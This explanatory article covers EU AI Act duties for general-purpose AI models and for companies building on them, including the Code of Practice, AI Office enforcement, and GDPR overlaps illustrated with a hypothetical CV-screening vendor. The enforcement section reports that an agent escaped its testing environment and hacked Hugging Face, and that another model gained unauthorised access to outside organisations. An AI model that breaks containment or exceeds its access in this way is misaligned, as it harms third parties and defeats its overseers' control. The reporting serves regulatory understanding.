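The result can change if the insurer doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't be expected to estimate it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the substitute thresholds as a third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. For this model, the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The insurer would still be well below it, but a project using 100 billion tokens would exceed it despite using less than 1% of the original computing. A company that plans heavy fine-tuning should therefore ask the developer how much computing the original model took.

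Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. Someone can remove a model's safety training with very little computing power, and the result may be far more dangerous than the original. The guidelines are not binding and describe the one-third figure as indicative, so a company that did this could not safely rely on staying below it.

Van Eecke and Regenhardt add that a company must meet the rules for AI systems whether or not it becomes a model provider. For most companies, these rules matter more than the ones for model providers. If the insurer uses its fine-tuned model to price life insurance, it has a high-risk system regardless of the 0.007% figure.

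A company can also become a model provider without fine-tuning. If a developer explicitly excludes a model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider. It would then need documentation about training it did not carry out. The April slides don't cover this case. A company should check a model's licence for such an exclusion before it starts work.

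### American resistance, and who signed

The Code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out ten weeks late. In its post on the April webinar, Cooley attributes the delay to resistance from industry, "particularly from major US tech firms", and pressure from the US administration. The post names no company and cites no document, so it is better evidence of what Van Eecke and Regenhardt thought than of why the Code was late.

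Most of the large American developers signed anyway. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

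Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), published when the first signatories became public. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have the same legal duties as the signatories if they supply models in the EU.

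### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information, test models and order changes. It can also impose fines, up to the same maximum as for most other breaches of the Act. In extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

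Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

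That week, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these companies had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

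The hardest case so far concerns two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

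In November the Commission asked for more information, and its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had to report every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether it had affected the EU and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

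Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission replies, reasonably, that providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from development as well as from use, and that an agent attacking another company's servers during a test is a good example. This argument is weaker for a model that its developer never intends to release.

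Van Eecke and Regenhardt had suggested that following the Code could reduce "the risk of enforcement or penalties". OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and the AI Office still investigated them. But the office had specific incidents to look into, and it might have treated a company that had not signed more harshly. The effect on fines is still untested, because the Commission has so far announced requests for information but no penalties against model providers.

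Critics want it to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check these declarations. The AI Office is now exploring one way to check them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", where independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's.

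## How does he advise companies to prepare, and where does data protection law come in?

Most companies will never have to answer the AI Office's questions about a model, but they do need to know where to begin preparing. Van Eecke and Regenhardt's April 2025 slides end with six one-line steps. As a hypothetical example of how the steps apply, a company in Ohio sells a CV-screening tool to a private employer in Antwerp. The tool runs on a language model licensed from another developer and gives every applicant a score.

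### The six steps, applied to one company

1. **Check whether the Act applies.** It does. The tool infers its scores from CVs, so it is an AI system, and the vendor sells it in the EU. The Act also covers the employer, as a deployer based in Belgium.
2. **Check whether the rules for systems or models apply.** The vendor provides a system. It would also count as a model provider if it fine-tuned the model very heavily, or if the model's developer had excluded the EU market.
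3. **Work out the company's role.** The vendor is a provider and the employer a deployer. If the vendor uses the tool to hire for its own office in Dublin, it is a deployer there too. Because it is based outside the EU, Article 22 will also require it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU.
4. **Look for prohibited practices.** Comparing a written CV with a job description is allowed. If the vendor adds video interviews and scores how nervous candidates look, it is selling emotion recognition for recruitment, which has been illegal since February 2025.
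5. **Train staff and others involved.** Both companies have this duty, known as AI literacy.
6. **Consider EU privilege rules when documenting.** Legal privilege allows a company to withhold certain communications with its lawyers from an authority.

The slides don't explain the sixth step, but an American company could easily overestimate how far legal privilege protects it in Europe. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice has limited privilege to independent lawyers admitted in Europe, which excludes in-house counsel and American law firms. No court has settled whether the same limits apply under the AI Act. National privilege rules may matter more in this example, because a Belgian authority would normally supervise the tool. The AI Office has exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company or group makes both. Privilege doesn't justify withholding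 the technical documentation that the Act requires, so the vendor should keep its test results separate from its lawyers' opinions about them.

None of the six steps directly covers whether the system is high-risk, the classification that affects this vendor's costs the most. The omission was understandable in April 2025, but a company using the list now should add this check after the fourth step. A recruitment tool is high-risk, so the vendor has until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules.

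The vendor should start early on its agreement with the model's developer. Article 25 requires the two to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will give so that the vendor can comply fully. The European Union's amending law made breaches of this duty punishable by the same maximum fines as other breaches of the high-risk rules. A small vendor that licenses a model on standard terms may need months to get such an agreement.

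### AI literacy, before and after the Omnibus

The AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk. It covers a company's staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on its behalf, such as an outside recruiter. Training should suit what people already know, where they use the system and whom it affects. The vendor's engineers might learn how old hiring data can distort a ranking, while the employer's recruiters need to know what the score means and when to disregard it.

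Companies found the duty hard to interpret, and Van Eecke and Regenhardt listed "How to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy in practice?" among the common problems. They pointed to a Commission collection of other companies' programmes, which included videos, podcasts, handouts and advanced courses for technical staff. Copying a programme from the collection does not create a presumption of compliance. They also asked whether anyone could be punished for neglecting the duty. The Act sets no specific maximum fine for it and leaves penalties to the member states.

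The original Article 4 required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission and the member states must help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

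In Cooley's post on the Omnibus, Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe this as a shift from a duty on companies to one on the Commission and member states. Their description is misleading, because the first paragraph of the new article still puts a duty on companies, but they correctly add that the substance of the obligation remains and that companies have less to prove.

In practice, the employer in Antwerp gains little from the change. When the high-risk rules begin to apply, it will have to assign competent people to oversee the tool, and the Omnibus did not relax that requirement.

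### Should companies have paused?

Van Eecke's advice on when to do compliance work has changed with the politics. In early December 2025, two weeks after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, companies were freezing their compliance work. According to Cooley's notice of a Politico article, he warned in it that any work done then could be wasted if the rules changed. About a week later, he and Eastwood advised companies to plan for the later dates while modelling an early start, and to have a contingency plan in case the Omnibus came too late and the old deadline applied. In July 2026, he and Regenhardt wrote in a post, "Do not stand down on compliance planning."

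The two pieces of advice from December conflict if "any work" means all compliance work. But the phrase is from Cooley's summary, and Van Eecke may have meant only work that depended on details still under negotiation. A company could not usefully measure its product against unfinished standards. It could still list its AI systems, check them for prohibited practices and train its staff, which would be useful whatever the new dates were. On this reading, his advice is consistent, because he is telling companies to delay the most detailed high-risk work while the law is uncertain and resume it once the law is settled, as it was by July 2026.

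In December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act delays could be separated out* that the Commission was considering a separate proposal for the delay in case the larger package stalled. Van Eecke and Eastwood, writing two days later, thought that more was at stake without such a proposal.

The warning about wasted work proved too pessimistic for most companies. The Omnibus changed the dates but kept most of the high-risk requirements, so a vendor that spent that winter testing its tool for bias can still use the results. Machinery makers risked wasting more work because their products moved to a different regime. Relying on the proposal also carried risks. For example, a company could have stopped preparing to register systems it had judged not to be high-risk, but the final law kept that duty. Van Eecke and Eastwood had sensibly told companies to keep the evidence behind such judgements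 even if the registration duty disappeared.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported other experts' warnings that early movers gain an advantage, so companies might be better off continuing to prepare during the pause. In the example, the advantage would probably be commercial, because the employer in Antwerp will need usable instructions and logs from December 2027 and may prefer a supplier that can already show them.

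Preparing early looks like the better choice for this vendor, though there is a reasonable case for waiting. A tool that reaches the market before the deadline is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. But this vendor depends on another company's model. If that company retires the model in 2028, the vendor may have to redesign its tool and then meet all the high-risk rules at short notice.

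### What the GDPR already requires

The GDPR already governs what the vendor and the employer do with applicants' data, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The employer may already be breaking the law if it lets the tool reject the lowest-scoring half of applicants without anyone reviewing them.

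Although Van Eecke made his name in data protection, little of what he has published about AI deals with the GDPR in any detail. That little includes comparisons with the AI Act, such as the one he and Regenhardt make between the two laws' maximum fines. Unless the vendor engages in a prohibited practice, it risks a larger fine under the GDPR. With a turnover of 1 billion euros, it could be fined up to 30 million for breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules and up to 40 million under the GDPR for using applicants' data without a legal basis. Their doubt about a second "Brussels effect" makes no difference to this vendor, because both laws bind it directly.

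The other comparison concerns transparency. According to Cooley's post on the April 2025 webinar, providers must inform users about an AI system's capabilities and limits, "echoing GDPR-style privacy notices". The parallel is loose for the vendor, whose instructions go to the employer rather than the applicants, but closer for the employer. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), which charts the overlaps between the two laws, pairs the GDPR's notices with a deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. The employer could put both notices in one document.

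The same chart shows that a deployer's duty to keep a high-risk system's logs, which may contain personal data, can complicate an applicant's request to have data erased.

### A legal basis for training

Van Eecke and Eastwood devote two sentences of their December 2025 article to advice on the GDPR. They recommend that companies reassess their legal bases for training models and using sensitive data, and treat bias correction in a model separately from bias correction in a system.

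The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal bases. Private companies that train AI often rely on "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. The main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish data protection authority requested. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national authorities. Its test has three steps, and the vendor would have to pass all of them to train its tool on old CVs:

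1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Improving a product that ranks applicants could qualify, while a vague plan for future AI projects would not.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the aim. The vendor can't justify using photographs and home addresses if the tool works without them.
3. The applicants' interests and rights must not override the vendor's interest. What people could reasonably expect matters here, and someone who applied for a job in Antwerp in 2023 would hardly expect the CV to train an American product.

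Safeguards can improve the vendor's chances at the third step only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. If the vendor collects public career profiles from the web instead, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend defining in advance what to collect, filtering out unnecessary data and avoiding sites that clearly oppose scraping. The EDPB adopted these guidelines in July for public consultation, so they may change.

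A developer may have unlawfully used personal data to train the model underneath the tool. The EDPB does not treat trained models as automatically anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain such data through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. If the model is anonymous, the developer's breach should not affect its later use. If it still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should make an appropriate check that the developer did not break the law. The check should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It should be more thorough for riskier uses, such as screening job applicants.

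### Using sensitive data to correct bias

A company that wants to know whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority may need to know applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits processing ethnicity and other "special categories" of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company needs only an ordinary legal basis to check for bias against women or older applicants.

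The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, with a looser test. Van Eecke and Eastwood described the wider scope and noted that the processing conditions would stay the same. Parliament and the Council accepted the wider scope but restored the strict necessity test for everyone, as Van Eecke and Regenhardt correctly reported in July 2026.

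The rule is now in Article 4a, which companies can already use. Among other things, a company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. If the company is not carrying out a high-risk provider's duties, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

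The vendor might begin with invented CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the scores differ, the vendor has found a bias without collecting anyone's ethnicity, and it probably can't claim that it needed real data to do so. If the invented CVs show no bias but the employer still suspects that schools and postcodes combine to push some groups down the ranking, the vendor has a better argument for using real applicants' ethnicity. It would still have to meet all the conditions of Article 4a and have a legal basis under the GDPR.

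Van Eecke and Eastwood's advice to separate the two levels is useful here because the bias may come from the language model or from the way the vendor turns its output into scores. If it comes from the model, the vendor cannot send the ethnicity data to the developer, because Article 4a forbids access by other parties. The vendor can report what it found, but the developer must then have its own justification for any use of sensitive data. Each company therefore needs its own account of what it processes and why.

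They recommend making that separation through data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The AI Act separately requires some deployers to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments. The private employer in Antwerp would probably need only the data protection assessment. A Belgian ministry using the same tool would probably need both, but under the Omnibus it can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

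The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In June 2026, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that they would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. A draft was expected soon and a final version possibly by the end of the year, but there was no sign of either by early December. At the conference where the EDPB previewed the guidelines, Stephan Geering, who oversees privacy and AI at the education technology company Blackboard, said of bias detection that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

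The Commission has also proposed a broader Digital Omnibus, separate from the AI Omnibus, which is likely to change how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. It was still going through the legislative process in late October, according to Fazlioglu (2026) in *EU AI Act*.
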